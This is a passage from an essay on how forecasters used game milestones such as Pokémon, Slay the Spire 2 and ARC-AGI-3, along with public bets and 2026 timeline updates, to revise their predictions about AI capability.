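This is an unusually good use of a game milestone because both of them said in advance what result would change their views and in which direction, and they chose a game that tested the ability they disagreed about. Numbers would have made it better still. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* turned the question into a market with a deadline at the end of 2025, but with looser conditions. One new type of game would be enough, and the AI did not need to have trained on games at all. The market's probability was 39 percent in April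 2025 and 26 percent by July. That year's models scored only 8.5 percent of the median human score on AI GameStore, so on a plain reading of Cotra's question, the demonstration did not happen in time.

Cotra made another forecast about games in January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave an 80 percent chance that by the end of the year an AI with only generic software around it would play Pokémon or something equally hard at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June a newer model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and Cotra counted the forecast as fulfilled.

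She also argued that computation is the fairest basis for comparing people with machines. By her rough figures, a child's brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and a leading model uses 4 × 10^11 for each token. A child who plays for 50 hours would use as much computation as a model that processes 450 million tokens. On that measure, she thought Claude learned the game considerably more efficiently than the child. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the model and what it had already read about Pokémon, as well as the child's previous ten years.

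Her harder forecast, which she put at 20 percent, allowed for that problem. She chose Slay the Spire 2, a card game too new for a model to have memorised much about it, and required a win rate like that of a top player after 50 hours. By August, AI agents with software built for the game had won 6 of 10 runs on the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. AI had succeeded early at the familiar game but not yet at the unfamiliar one, which is what one would expect if prior knowledge still accounted for a good part of the models' success.

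Games also appear in at least one public bet. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Others include writing a Pulitzer-level book and making a Nobel-level discovery. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, with the money going to charity, so he needs about a 91 percent chance of eight successes to break even. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The video game task isn't one of those, and because it is only one of ten, Brundage could win or lose the bet whether or not AI masters new games.

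When Kokotajlo and Erdil later looked for a bet of their own, they settled on a question about AI assistants rather than a game. They asked when assistants would let Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't program, carry out most of his ideas for machine learning experiments without human engineers. According to a comment under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15.

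### What changes forecasts now

In the same comments, the three forecasters explained how their views had developed in the first year or so after the debate, and none of them gave games as a reason. Cotra shortened her forecast because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours. Erdil was most struck by AI companies' revenue, and moved his median for automating remote work from 40 years away to 30. Kokotajlo kept his forecast at 2027.

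The forecasts of late 2026 rest on similar evidence. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses several methods to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes three, which each author weights, and mainly adds material on revenue and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the people who build it. It also found that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

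The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised his forecast in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and a major reason is how quickly it advanced in mathematics.

Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel takes the progress in mathematics as a sign of what is coming elsewhere, but Erdil had argued in an earlier discussion that great leaps in mathematics and coding had not brought comparable gains in planning and common sense (*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*). Even so, his median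 was around 2063 in the 2023 debate. The definitions differ a little, but his forecast has moved by more than 20 years in three years, more than those of most people he disagrees with.

François Chollet moved his AGI date earlier after Astra's result, and he is the clear case of someone who changed a forecast because of ARC-AGI-3. He had designed the test around his own idea of intelligence, so a surprising result bore directly on his forecast. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI can do AI research, and the speed of AI research is a much more direct measure of that than a game score. However, the estimate of that speed covers only one company, and outsiders can't easily check it.

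AI progress has surprised forecasters in other ways too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies. In August, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted in January, with mathematics well ahead and games a bit ahead. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI as well.

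Games are still useful to forecasters for checking whether AI has a particular ability that it seems to lack. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how much models improve from one game to the next when they repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. In July 2026 Epoch AI saw little evidence of improvement. Learning from repeated play is close to the ability that Cotra asked Erdil about in 2023, and it matters for jobs because an employee who doesn't learn from experience is of little use. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are more encouraging, but they cover only the few hundred moves of a short puzzle game. A model that kept getting better at Earthborne Rangers over many games, without anyone retraining it, would give Erdil a better reason to shorten his forecast than another perfect score on puzzles.
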